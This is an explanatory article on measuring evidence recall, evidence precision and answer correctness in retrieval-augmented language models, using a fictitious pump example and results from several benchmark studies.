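# Measuring Evidence Recall and Precision Separately from Answer Correctness in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models

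## What are evidence recall, evidence precision and answer correctness?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model, which uses it to answer a question. The name dates from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the search is useful because training fixes what a model knows, so the model does not have a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news unless somebody supplies them.

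Evidence recall is the share of the required evidence that reaches the language model. Evidence precision is the share of the text reaching the model that supports the answer. Answer correctness measures whether the model's output agrees with a reference answer prepared in advance.

### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into passages, called chunks. The crudest method cuts at a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and lets neighbouring passages overlap a little. This is fast, but it can separate a statement from its context, leaving "it moved in 2014" in one passage and the name of the firm in the one before.

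An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores the vectors. The retriever, the part of the system that selects passages, converts the question with the same embedding model and returns the *k* passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector, where *k* is a number the designer picks (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026, *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*).

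This method is called dense retrieval. Sparse retrieval is older and uses a formula such as BM25 to score a passage by the words it shares with the question. It works poorly when a passage paraphrases the question. For example, in a search for "moved its head office", the phrase "relocated its headquarters" adds almost nothing to a passage's score. Sparse retrieval is often more reliable for rare names and product codes, though, and many systems run both methods and merge the two rankings.

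The retriever's list is a first draft. Many systems pass it to a reranker, a slower model that reorders the candidates so that the useful ones come first, and some then prune it, dropping passages or single sentences that look useless. Whatever survives is the evidence pack, the set of passages that reaches the reader for one question. The reader is the language model that writes the answer. In the usual design the system simply pastes the pack into the prompt along with the question. (Many papers write "generator" for the reader and "context" for the pack.)

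Recall and precision can be calculated for the list at any of these stages, and the values will differ from stage to stage. The reader receives only the pack, so *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) sets *k* to five in all its retrieval measures to match the five passages that go into the prompt.

### The Orla question

Suppose a collection holds documents about pumps and the firms that sell them, and someone asks, "In what year did the maker of the Orla pump move its head office?" The pump and the firms are fictitious, so the answer can't have been in any model's training data.

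Answering the question takes two documents. A product sheet contains the sentence "Haldry Marine makes the Orla, a hand-operated bilge pump." A company history contains the sentence "Haldry Marine moved its head office from Aldmouth to Port Senn in 2014." The first has no date and the second has no mention of the Orla, so the reader has to join them on the firm's name.

These two passages are the gold evidence, the passages or facts that annotators marked as required to support the reference answer, which here is "2014". *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test set built on the collected prose of five Chinese writers, defines a question's fan-in as the number of distinct documents needed to support its answer. The Orla question has a fan-in of two. If both sentences were in the company history, it would still have two pieces of gold evidence but a fan-in of one.

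A retriever might rank the collection like this:

| Rank | Passage | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Product sheet: Haldry Marine makes the Orla | Gold evidence |
| 2–3 | A review of the Orla; a guide to replacing its valve | Near misses |
| 4–5 | News items: Corvane Pumps moved its head office in 2011, Ostrey Pumps in 2017 | Near misses |
| 6–7 | A price list of Orla spare parts; an article on why pump firms relocate | Near misses |
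| 8 | Company history: Haldry Marine moved its head office in 2014 | Gold evidence |
| 9–10 | An advertisement for the Orla; a third firm's change of address | Near misses |

A near-miss passage is on the right topic but does not support the answer. Wu and colleagues chose single-author collections because they contain many such passages. A single writer returns to the same themes in the same vocabulary, so the text closest to a question often does not help answer it. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, use the similar term "distracting passages" for text that is related in meaning to the question but does not contain its answer.

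The company history ranks only eighth because the question does not contain the name Haldry Marine. Its only overlap with the question is the topic of a head office moving, while the items on Corvane Pumps and Ostrey Pumps share both that topic and the word "pump". A system could get around this by searching twice, first for the maker's name and then for the maker's move.

### Computing recall and precision

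Write *G* for the set of gold passages and *P* for the set of passages in the pack. The formulas are those of any textbook on document search, such as the one behind the slides of Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, in *Retrieval Evaluation*:

evidence recall = |*G* ∩ *P*| / |*G*|

evidence precision = |*G* ∩ *P*| / |*P*|

The bars denote the number of members in a set, and *G* ∩ *P* is the set of gold passages in the pack. Recall divides the number of these passages by the number the answer required, and precision divides it by the number the system delivered.

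If the system sends the top five passages to the reader, the pack holds one of the two gold passages and four near misses. Recall is 1/2 and precision is 1/5. Other cuts of the same ranking give other packs:

| Pack | Contents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | Product sheet, four near misses | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Top ten | Both gold passages, eight near misses | 2/2 = 1 | 2/10 = 1/5 |
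| Top one | Product sheet only | 1/2 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Reranked, then cut to two | Both gold passages only | 2/2 = 1 | 2/2 = 1 |

The top five and the top ten have the same precision, but only the top ten contains the year 2014. The top five and the top one have the same recall, but the top one is just the product sheet, which gives the reader no year. The top five gives it two wrong years, 2011 and 2017, each for a pump firm that moved its head office.

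According to Wu and colleagues, high recall with low precision means that the system retrieved sufficient support but also too much other material, while high precision with low recall means that the pack contains little irrelevant material but is incomplete. The top ten and the reranked pair also have full coverage, which requires every necessary piece of gold evidence to be in the pack and gives no partial credit.

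*Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a section of a 2008 textbook, describes how recall and precision respond differently as the list of retrieved passages grows. Adding an irrelevant passage lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged. Adding a relevant one raises recall, and also raises precision unless it was already perfect. Recall therefore never falls as *k* grows, and a system that returned the whole collection would have a recall of 1.

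Precision also has a ceiling, however good the search is. The Orla question has two gold passages, so the highest possible precision is 2/5, or 0.4, for a pack of five passages and 1.0 for a pack of two. In the textbook's example, a collection has eight relevant documents, so even a perfect system can reach only 0.4 over its top twenty results. This ceiling is one reason to state the pack size next to the score.

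In real test sets, recall and precision don't always share a numerator. Wu and colleagues compute recall by counting the gold items that the pack covers, and precision by counting the passages in the pack that support at least one gold item. Suppose a second product sheet with the same sentence about Haldry Marine replaced one of the near misses in the top five. Precision would rise to 2/5, but recall would stay at 1/2 because the second sheet repeats a fact that the pack already had. The scores also depend on whether researchers count documents, passages, sentences or single facts.

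A judge model, a language model that grades the work of other systems, can estimate precision without gold evidence by labeling each passage in the pack as relevant or not. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a question about a company's revenue growth from 2023 to 2024. The retriever returns three passages: revenue was $8 million in 2023, revenue was $10 million in 2024, and the company has its headquarters in Zurich. If the judge model accepts only the first two, precision is 2/3. Recall is harder to estimate because its denominator includes evidence that may never have reached the pack, so someone has to establish what evidence the answer required.

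Recall and precision come from information retrieval, the study of searching document collections, and are decades older than language models. Kent, Berry and colleagues (1955) described both in *Machine literature searching VIII*, along with sampling methods for estimating how many relevant documents a search had missed. Later retrieval measures, many of which give more weight to the top of the list, assume that a person reads the results from the top down, pays less attention further down and skips anything useless. Trappolini and colleagues object that a language model takes in all the retrieved passages at once, and that a distracting passage can mislead it even if a human reader would have skipped that passage.

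The standard for what counts has also become stricter. A review of the Orla pump is relevant to someone looking up the Orla in a library catalogue, but it is not evidence of the year Haldry Marine moved, so evidence precision counts it as a miss.

### Grading the answer

Answer correctness measures agreement between the system's answer and the reference answer, regardless of the evidence the system had. An answer of "2014" counts as correct whether the reader took it from the company history or guessed. With the top-five pack, the most honest reply would be that the documents do not give the year, but that reply scores zero against the reference "2014". Some test sets give credit for such a reply, but only on questions that their annotators marked as unanswerable.

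The strictest grading method is exact match. *SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about short texts, defines it as the percentage of answers that exactly match any one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Later work such as *BOS Summary* (2026) also converts the text to lower case and collapses repeated spaces before the comparison. Under these rules "2014." matches "2014", but "In 2014" does not, because "in" is not an article. *Quasar* (2017), a set of trivia and software questions, reports that human testers lost credit for entering "0" where the reference was "zero". *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists number formats among the things to standardise before comparing answers.

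Token overlap is more lenient. It treats the answer and the reference as two bags of words and computes a precision and a recall between them. These are shares of words and have nothing to do with evidence, although papers often print "precision", "recall" and "F1" with no further label. If *s* is the number of shared words, then

word precision = *s* / words in the answer

word recall = *s* / words in the reference

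F1 = 2 × word precision × word recall / (word precision + word recall)

For the answer "In 2014" and the reference "2014", word precision is 1/2, word recall is 1 and F1 is 2/3. The full sentence "Haldry Marine moved its head office in 2014" is just as correct, but only one of its eight words is in the reference, so F1 falls to 2/9, about 0.22. The opposite error, a high score for a wrong answer, is worse. If that full sentence is the reference and the reader answers "Haldry Marine moved its head office in 2011", taking the year from the item on Corvane Pumps, seven of the eight words match and F1 is 0.875, even though the year is wrong.

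Such cases are the reason to have a judge model grade the answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of readers, the judge model returns 1 if the answer is consistent in meaning with the reference and 0 if it is not. *chATLAS* (2026), an assistant for physicists on the ATLAS experiment at CERN, uses a similar yes-or-no verdict alongside exact match and F1, though its developers caution that the verdict is subject to the limitations of the chosen judge. Wu and colleagues instead use a scale from 0 (incorrect or irrelevant) to 3 (complete and precise), which they convert to a score out of 100. Their judge model receives the question, the reference answer and a list of the claims a good answer should contain. On the Orla question, a reply that named Haldry Marine but gave no year would fail a yes-or-no check, but it might get a point on this scale.

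### Closed-book and oracle conditions

The same reader can also answer the same questions with no evidence or with perfect evidence. In the closed-book condition, it gets only the question. There is no pack, so only answer correctness can be measured, not recall or precision. A correct closed-book answer to the Orla question could only be a lucky guess, but a correct answer about a famous company would probably come from training. A high score on public questions therefore does not by itself show that retrieval contributed.

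In the oracle condition, the reader gets exactly the gold evidence, so recall and precision are both 1, as in the last row of the table of packs. This condition tests how well the reader answers when retrieval is perfect. Tang and colleagues recommend comparing closed-book answers, answers from retrieved text and answers from gold evidence to help distinguish information already in the model from information supplied by the documents. If the reader gets only the two sentences about Haldry Marine and still gives the wrong year, the fault lies with the reader or the grading.

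## Why can an answer score not show which stage failed?

For a single question, anyone can check whether the evidence pack contained the year 2014. A benchmark score averages over hundreds of questions and combines the retriever's failures with the reader's. Grouping the questions by whether the pack contained all the needed evidence separates the two kinds of failure.

### Splitting the score by coverage

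Take a test set of *N* questions. On *N*₁ of them the pack held all the gold evidence, and the system answered *R*₁ of those correctly. On the other *N*₀ questions some or all of the evidence was missing, and the system still answered *R*₀ correctly. Then

accuracy = (*R*₁ + *R*₀) / *N* = (*N*₁/*N*) × (*R*₁/*N*₁) + (*N*₀/*N*) × (*R*₀/*N*₀)

Here *N*₁/*N* is the rate of full coverage, *C*. The fraction *R*₁/*N*₁ is accuracy with full coverage, *a*₁, and *R*₀/*N*₀ is accuracy without it, *a*₀. So

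accuracy = *C*·*a*₁ + (1 − *C*)·*a*₀

This only regroups the right answers, so it holds for any system on any test set. But it has three unknowns on the right and one number on the left, and very different systems can end up with the same score. Here are two that both score 65%, with the counts per 100 questions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage, *C* | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy with full coverage, *a*₁ | 0.70 | 0.95 |
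| Accuracy without it, *a*₀ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Evidence present, answer right | 63 | 57 |
| Evidence present, answer wrong | 27 | 3 |
| Evidence absent, answer right | 2 | 8 |
| Evidence absent, answer wrong | 8 | 32 |
| **Score** | **65** | **65** |

System A makes 27 of its 35 errors with all the evidence in the prompt. A perfect retriever would lift it only to 70%, while a reader as good as System B's would lift it to 87.5%. System B is the other way round. A reader that never failed on a complete pack would bring it to 68%, and System A's coverage would bring it to 87.5%. (Whether the search, the reranker or the pruning lost System B's evidence is a further question, which takes a count at each of those stages.)

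Improving either search or the reader also raises accuracy more when the other works well, because each extra point of coverage adds *a*₁ − *a*₀ points of accuracy and each extra point of *a*₁ adds *C* points.

*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) contains a similar formula. It multiplies the probability that the retriever returns the right passages by the probability that the model answers correctly from them, and compares the product with the model's closed-book accuracy. If closed-book accuracy is high enough, imperfect retrieval can make the system worse. However, the product corresponds only to *C*·*a*₁, so it omits the correct answers the model gives without the evidence, which are 8 of the 65 in System B.

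### Why a repair may miss its forecast

The 87.5% forecast for System B assumes that its reader would also answer 95% of the newly covered questions correctly. This is risky because the questions a retriever misses are not a random sample. Evidence is hard to find for a question that needs four documents or shares few words with them, and such a question may well be hard to answer too.

Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, give enough figures to check this on 50 "bridge" questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia. A bridge question has the same shape as the Orla question: the second document is reachable only through a name that the question leaves out. The ordinary retriever had full coverage on 22% of them. The researchers then used a knowledge graph, a network of names and relations extracted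 from the articles, to add up to two linked passages per question. Coverage rose to 46%. The results, averaged over four readers, were:

| | *C* | *a*₁ | *a*₀ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retriever | 0.22 | 0.977 | 0.346 | 0.485 |
| With linked passages | 0.46 | 0.913 | 0.435 | 0.655 |

When coverage more than doubled, *a*₁ fell because the expansion moved harder questions into the covered group, as Jonah and colleagues point out, not because the readers had become worse. Before the expansion, the four readers gave 44 answers with full coverage, and 43 were right. Afterwards they gave 92, and 84 were right. The expansion only added passages, so the original questions stayed covered. If the readers did as well on those as before, they were right on 41 of the 48 new answers, or about 85%, compared with almost 98% on the old ones.

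Total accuracy was still slightly above the 63.6% predicted from the old *a*₁ and *a*₀, because *a*₀ also rose. This may have happened because the added passages supplied partial evidence, or because the questions left in the uncovered group were easier to answer without the evidence. The averages are consistent with both explanations.

An oracle condition avoids the extrapolation because it measures the reader on every question, including the ones the retriever misses. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran one in *VELD-QA* on questions about long PDF documents, giving half credit for partly correct answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.7% with the gold pages and 74.9% with the top three pages from a retriever. Perfect page retrieval would raise this reader's score by about 7 points and leave about 18 points of error.

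The gap between oracle and retrieved scores depends on the reader as well as the retriever. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 18.7 points when given retrieved pages instead of the gold ones, while GPT-5.5 lost 4.7. Both used the same retriever, so coverage should have been identical. The difference must come from how well each reader handles irrelevant pages alongside the gold ones and how often it answers correctly when a gold page is missing.

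### How right answers arise without the evidence

Both systems in the worked example had an *a*₀ of 0.20, but the value varies widely in real tests. Jonah and colleagues found 0 on questions about a collection of scanned scientific pages, 0.58 on questions that span several computer-science papers, and 0.71 on HotpotQA questions that compare two named things. They suspect the better-known documents were in the models' training data.

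Training knowledge is the most obvious source of such answers, but a reader can also guess, and on a yes-or-no question it will be right about half the time. It can also work from partial evidence. If the pack held the history of Haldry Marine but not the product sheet, a reader might assume Haldry makes the Orla because no other pump firm was mentioned, and answer "2014". Or the pack may contain evidence that was never labeled. A trade magazine might report that the Orla's maker moved in 2014, and if the annotators never saw that article, the coverage score counts the pack as incomplete.

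Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, tried to avoid relying on labels. They define a question and its context as having sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. This definition uses neither a reference answer nor gold passages, so it can be applied to a live system, where nobody has written the answer down in advance.

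A context can be sufficient even if it is wrong. A pack that states that Haldry Marine makes the Orla and that Haldry moved in 2013 is sufficient because it supports a definite answer. Facts in the context can be combined, but only without inventing a link between them. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't settle where Bob was born unless the context adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The context must also resolve any ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

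To apply the definition at scale, the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge, giving it instructions and one worked example. They also labeled 115 question-context pairs by hand, choosing difficult ones in which the context often named the right person or place without answering the question. The judge agreed with the human label in 93% of cases. Checking whether the reference answer appeared in the text matched the human label in 81%, even though this method used the reference answer and the judge did not.

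Joren and colleagues then sorted the answers of several models on three public test sets by whether the judge had called the context sufficient. The leading models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered correctly in 35–62% of the cases with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues believe this was mostly because the models could already answer those questions closed-book, but many correct answers remained after they removed such questions. In the cases they read, they found yes-or-no questions, choices between two options, ambiguous questions that the model had interpreted as intended, and questions requiring several connected facts, where the model supplied a missing one itself. Some cases were errors by the judge or the grader.

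Some answers were also marked wrong even though the context was sufficient. In some cases, the source contradicted the reference answer, so the reader lost credit by reporting its source correctly. In others, the reader failed to combine the facts or do the arithmetic.

### Newer measurements and the four-way split

The models in that study date from 2024, so the 35–62% range may not hold for current ones. Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) report a comparable measurement on newer models in *IRB*. They generated 1,000 questions automatically from Wikipedia sentences and used the web pages cited for each sentence as the gold documents. Each model received five documents per question. When these included all the gold documents, GPT-5 answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. When any gold document was missing, it answered 55.4% correctly and 18.1% incorrectly, and declined the rest. Across eight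 models, accuracy with gold documents missing ranged from 30% to 55%.

They also ran every model closed-book, which allows a finer split. Each question falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model had answered it correctly from memory and whether the retriever had found the gold documents. These are the shares of correct answers with retrieval, on questions whose premise was true:

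| Group | Right closed-book? | Gold documents retrieved? | GPT-5 | Range over eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Yes | Yes | 96.9% | 88.5–97.4% |
| Resilience | Yes | No | 87.9% | 68.2–90.0% |
| Augmentation | No | Yes | 84.4% | 82.3–88.2% |
| "Hopeless" | No | No | 53.7% | 40.2–54.2% |

The augmentation row is the cleanest measure of reading, because the model could not produce the answer on its own. In this row, models whose closed-book scores differ widely come within six points of each other once they are given the documents.

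In the "hopeless" row, the models had neither the answer nor the gold documents, yet they were still right about half the time. Do and colleagues suggest that other documents also contained the answer, or that the retrieved documents held enough for the model to deduce or recall it. The first explanation is quite likely on this test set, because its gold documents are only the pages that a Wikipedia editor happened to cite. To the extent that this explanation holds, the measured *a*₀ includes questions for which the evidence was present.

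A second test set supports this reading. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, searched their collections for passages that repeat each gold fact and counted those as gold too, which made a recorded miss more likely to be real. They made the same four-way split with GPT-5 Mini. On questions about company filings that the model had missed closed-book and for which the retriever had not found all the evidence, it was right 24.9% of the time. In the "hopeless" row of *IRB*, the same model was right 51.5% of the time. The collections differ, so labels can't be the whole explanation, but the figure is lower in *RARE*, as one would expect with more complete labels.

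The two studies' results differ much more on how often the model kept its correct closed-book answers when retrieval failed. In *IRB*, GPT-5 Mini kept 88.2% of them. On Cho and Lee's Wikipedia questions, it kept 9.6% and mostly declined to answer the rest.

The wording of the prompt may be part of the reason. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no context. When given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from the context, it declined to answer any of the 147 questions. Asked which team Kaepernick had played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" closed-book and "Not enough information" when retrieval missed. The closed-book run had to use a different instruction, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, closed-book accuracy is a poor stand-in for *a*₀. One sentence in the prompt can determine whether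 a model uses what it learned in training, and a user who wants every answer to come from the documents may prefer an *a*₀ of zero.

With no document, GPT-6 Astra scored 19.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.4% on the *VELD-QA* questions, which suggests how much training knowledge alone can contribute to the newest models' answers.

### Why the gap between accuracy and coverage misleads

A tempting shortcut is to subtract coverage from accuracy and treat the difference as the share of answers that did not come from the evidence. Rearranging the formula shows why this fails:

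accuracy − *C* = (1 − *C*)·*a*₀ − *C*·(1 − *a*₁)

The first term is the share of questions answered correctly without full coverage, and the second is the share answered wrongly with full coverage. Their difference can be close to zero even when both are large. On Cho and Lee's Wikipedia questions, accuracy was 80.81% and full coverage 80.88%, averaged over nine retrievers. Some errors on covered questions offset some right answers on uncovered ones, so the near match does not mean that the system answered exactly the questions for which it had the evidence. On their patent questions, accuracy was 2.2 percentage points below coverage because the reader often failed on technical passages that the retriever had found.

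The same problem affects the headline result of a medical study. Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026), in *RAG-X*, asked 59 questions about 11 US guidelines on preventive care. Their best system retrieved three passages per question and used Llama 3.1 8B as the reader. Its accuracy was 71%, but the retrieved passages contained the answer for only 57.6% of questions. The researchers call the 14-point gap an "Accuracy Fallacy" and sort the responses into four groups:

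| Group | Answer in the passages? | Follows the passages? | Share | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective use | Yes | Yes | 49.2% | 29 |
| Information blindness | Yes | No | 8.5% | 5 |
| Lucky guess | No | Yes | 33.9% | 20 |
| Correct rejection | No | No | The remainder | 5 |

The first two groups add up to 34 questions, which matches the hit rate of 57.6%. The reported accuracy of 71% corresponds to 42 correct answers, but effective use and lucky guesses together account for 49 questions, or 83%. At least seven of those 49 answers must therefore have been wrong, although the group names suggest that all of them were right.

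The mismatch arises from how the responses are grouped. Sivakumar and colleagues describe a lucky guess as a correct response produced without the evidence, but they assign responses to groups by an adherence score, without considering correctness. The score is a judge model's rating of how closely the response follows the retrieved passages, with a threshold of 0.7. If a reader model faithfully repeated the wrong age limit from an irrelevant passage, its response would count as a lucky guess.

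So the figures do not establish that a third of the responses were lucky guesses. The number of right answers given without evidence could be anywhere from 8 to 25, or 14% to 42% of the test. The minimum is the 14-point gap between 42 right answers and 34 hits, and it assumes that the reader got all 34 covered questions right. The maximum assumes that it got only 17 of those right, along with all 25 uncovered questions. Counting right and wrong answers separately for hits and misses would give the exact number. The concern behind the study is still reasonable, because even the minimum means that the reader correctly answered about one question in seven when the retrieved guidelines did not contain the answer, and the same reader scored 35% with no documents.

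### Refusals that happen to be correct

Everything so far assumes that the collection contains an answer to each question. If a test set also includes unanswerable questions and rewards refusing them, a retriever that misses evidence can raise the score on those questions by making the model more likely to refuse.

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, found this with QASPER-MP, their adaptation of a set of questions about research papers. Each question identifies its paper only by an author's surname or a few words of the title, and the paper sits among ten others from the same field. In one condition the reader received all 11 papers. In the other it received the three paragraphs that a retriever had ranked highest from the same 11. There were 50 questions, 38 answerable and 12 not, and a judge model gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 point. For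 GPT-5 the totals were almost equal:

| GPT-5 | All 11 papers | Three retrieved paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Points on 38 answerable questions | 23 | 19 |
| Points on 12 unanswerable questions | 1 | 4 |
| **Total out of 50** | **24** | **23** |
| Refusals on answerable questions | 15.8% | 31.6% |

Retrieval lowered the score by four points on questions that had answers, but gains on the other questions offset three of them. When the retriever missed the right paragraph, the reader received only text from elsewhere, so "Unanswerable" was a reasonable reply. The reader responded the same way on both kinds of question, but its reply counted as correct only when the question was labeled unanswerable.

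The five proprietary models in the test all declined to answer more of the answerable questions with retrieved paragraphs (24–40%) than with the full papers (13–18%). All five also scored higher on the answerable questions with the full papers. GPT-5's overall score, however, was higher with retrieved paragraphs accompanied by their papers' titles and abstracts (0.55) than with the full papers (0.48), even though it scored lower on the answerable questions (0.553 against 0.605).

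With only twelve unanswerable questions, a difference of three points on them could be chance. A larger run with 200 questions and three open-weight models gave more mixed results. On the 150 answerable questions, GLM-5.2 scored 0.735 with the full papers and 0.477 with retrieved paragraphs. On the 50 unanswerable ones, it scored 0.50 with the full papers and 0.68 with retrieved paragraphs. Its deficit with retrieved paragraphs was therefore 0.26 on the answerable questions and about 0.15 over all 200, which is still not a tie. The third model, Nemotron, did worse with retrieved paragraphs on both kinds of question, so its scores on the unanswerable questions did not hide the deficit.

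The best evidence that missed retrievals caused the refusals comes from an experiment that improved the search without changing the reader's prompt. Banerjee and colleagues first made the search harder by using the full collection of about 280 papers, then added each paper's title to its paragraphs before computing the paragraph vectors. Adding the titles raised the share of questions with all their gold evidence in the top ten from 43.5% to 61%. On the answerable questions, GPT-5's refusals fell from 27% to 20% and its score rose from 0.473 to 0.607. It had scored 0.757 with the full text of 11 papers, so the better search recovered a little under half of the difference between 0.473 and 0.757.

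## How is coverage of the required evidence measured?

In their experiment with paper titles, Banerjee and colleagues counted a question as covered only if all its gold paragraphs were in the top ten. Counting papers instead of paragraphs, or requiring only one gold paragraph in the top ten, would have given figures at least as high for the same searches. Researchers call all of these measures "recall", so a recall score means little unless they state what they counted and how they combined the counts.

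### Documents, passages, sentences and claims

Suppose the company history in the Orla example runs to several passages. A retriever returns the product sheet and the opening passage of the history. That passage covers Haldry Marine's start in Aldmouth and mentions that the firm later moved its head office to Port Senn, but it does not give the year. The recall of this pack depends on the unit:

| Unit | Gold items | Found | Recall |
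|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Product sheet; company history | Both | 1 |
| Passage | The passage naming the maker; the passage dating the move | The first | 1/2 |
| Sentence | The sentence naming the maker; the sentence dating the move | The first | 1/2 |
| Atomic claim | Haldry makes the Orla; Haldry moved its head office; the move was in 2014 | The first two | 2/3 |

An atomic claim is a statement that can't be split into smaller ones. Counting claims gives the pack some credit for the move, although the reader still can't answer the question. Document recall is perfect, which plainly overstates the pack's coverage.

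*Leave No Document Behind* (2024) tests models that read very long inputs. The answers to its financial questions draw on every document supplied, so it checks whether the retrieved passages include at least one from each document. Even with 50 passages, the best retrieval result met this condition for only 64% of questions. This figure is an upper limit on true coverage, because a passage from the right document may not contain the evidence.

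Passage labels are more exact, but they depend on how the software split the documents. If a developer changes the passage length, the old labels refer to passages that no longer exist. Banerjee and colleagues avoid this problem on one of their test sets, where each gold fact is an exact stretch of text in a named article. A passage of any length counts as a hit if it contains that text.

Some systems return summaries or knowledge-graph entries instead of passages. *A Matryoshka Hierarchical RAG for Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) treats recall as undefined for these systems, including RAPTOR, which groups passages into a tree and summarises each group. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a recall for RAPTOR in *Read the Route*, but any such figure depends on a rule for tracing a summary back to its source passages.

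### At least one, the average share, or all

Write *rᵢ* for the share of question *i*'s gold items that are in the pack, and *N* for the number of questions. Then

any-item recall = (number of questions with *rᵢ* > 0) / *N*

average recall = (sum of *rᵢ* over all questions) / *N*

all-item recall = (number of questions with *rᵢ* = 1) / *N*

All-item recall is the rate of full coverage, *C*. The original top-five pack for the Orla question, which contains the product sheet and four near misses, contributes 1 to any-item recall, 1/2 to average recall and 0 to all-item recall. If every question needs only one gold item, the three measures are equal. Otherwise, at the same pack size, any-item recall is at least as high as average recall, which is at least as high as all-item recall.

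They can differ greatly. Suppose a question needs four facts, and the retriever finds each one independently with probability 0.8. It misses all four with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so it finds at least one 99.8% of the time. It finds all four with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41. The same retriever does better when questions need fewer facts:

| Facts needed | At least one found | Average share found | All found |
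|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 80% | 51.2% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 80% | 41.0% |

To reach full coverage on 80% of four-fact questions, the retriever would have to find each fact with a probability of about 94.6%.

Independence is only an assumption, and without it, an average recall of 80% on four-fact questions can mean full coverage for anywhere between 20% and 80% of questions. Full coverage is 80% if the retriever finds all four facts for 80% of questions and none for the rest. It is 20% if the retriever misses exactly one fact for 80% of questions and finds all four for the rest.

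As a result, the two measures can rank systems differently, and a developer who chooses by average recall may pick the system that finds all the evidence for fewer questions. Liu and colleagues tested retrievers on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several linked Wikipedia articles, with five passages retrieved per question. NV-Embed-v2, a dense retriever, had an average recall of 76.8% and full coverage of 51.1%. RAPTOR had lower average recall (67.8%) but higher full coverage (61.4%). It tended to find either all of the evidence or very little, while NV-Embed-v2 more often found part of it.

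### One name for several measures

Older work on questions with a single answer usually measured Recall@*k*, which *Joint Passage Ranking for Diverse Multi-Answer Retrieval* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes as counting a success whenever the answer appears in the top *k* passages. For questions with several valid answers, such as what jobs Eli Whitney held, the paper proposes MRecall@*k*, which requires the passages to contain all the answers, or *k* of them if there are more than *k*. The score can therefore fall as more passages are retrieved. For a question with eight answers, five passages need to cover only five of them, while ten passages need to cover all eight.

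All-item recall has many other names. *HippoRAG* (2024), which describes a retriever based on a knowledge graph, calls it "all-recall", and Liu and colleagues call it All@5. *Leave No Document Behind* calls it "Recall@n", the name most papers use for the average share.

Even a written definition may not match the numbers. *PropRAG* (2025), which describes another graph-based retriever, defines its Recall@5 as the percentage of questions with at least one gold passage in the top five. The table in the same paper gives NV-Embed-v2 a score of 94.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions each have two gold passages. With two gold passages, *rᵢ* can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, so

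average recall = (any-item recall + all-item recall) / 2

Liu and colleagues measured the same retriever on 800 questions from the same HotpotQA sample and found an average recall of 94.8% and full coverage of 89.8%. Any-item recall must therefore have been about 2 × 94.8 − 89.8 = 99.8%. The 94.5% in *PropRAG* is much closer to the average, so the table almost certainly reports average recall and the definition is wrong.

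The same formula helps interpret reported improvements. On HotpotQA, HyperAddress, the retriever that Liu and colleagues built, beat PropRAG by 2.1 points in average recall and 4.2 points in full coverage. Both systems had an any-item recall of 99.7%, meaning they found at least one of the two passages for that share of questions. The whole improvement therefore came from finding the second passage more often, which is why the gain in full coverage is exactly twice the gain in average recall.

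Comparing average recall with full coverage can also mislead if the pack sizes differ. *Beyond One-Shot Expansion* (Yun and Kim, 2026) reports average recall for the top five passages but full coverage for the top ten. On HotpotQA, a retriever called IRCoT has an average recall of 88.75% and full coverage of 93.3%, which would be impossible at a single pack size. The paper also reports both measures for ten passages on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need two to four linked facts. A standard dense retriever had an average recall of 59.9% but full coverage of only 27.1%. The paper's own method, which searches in rounds and uses earlier results to decide what to look for next, reached 80.4% and 57.0%.

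### Coverage on MultiHop-RAG

Banerjee and colleagues measured both any-item and all-item recall on MultiHop-RAG, a collection of 609 news articles with questions that draw on several of them. They removed the unanswerable questions, leaving 2,255, each with two to four gold facts. They then split the articles into 6,296 overlapping passages of 256 tokens. For each question, they ranked the passages by embedding similarity, using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and recorded the rank of the first passage that contained each gold fact.

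| Passages retrieved | At least one gold fact | All gold facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

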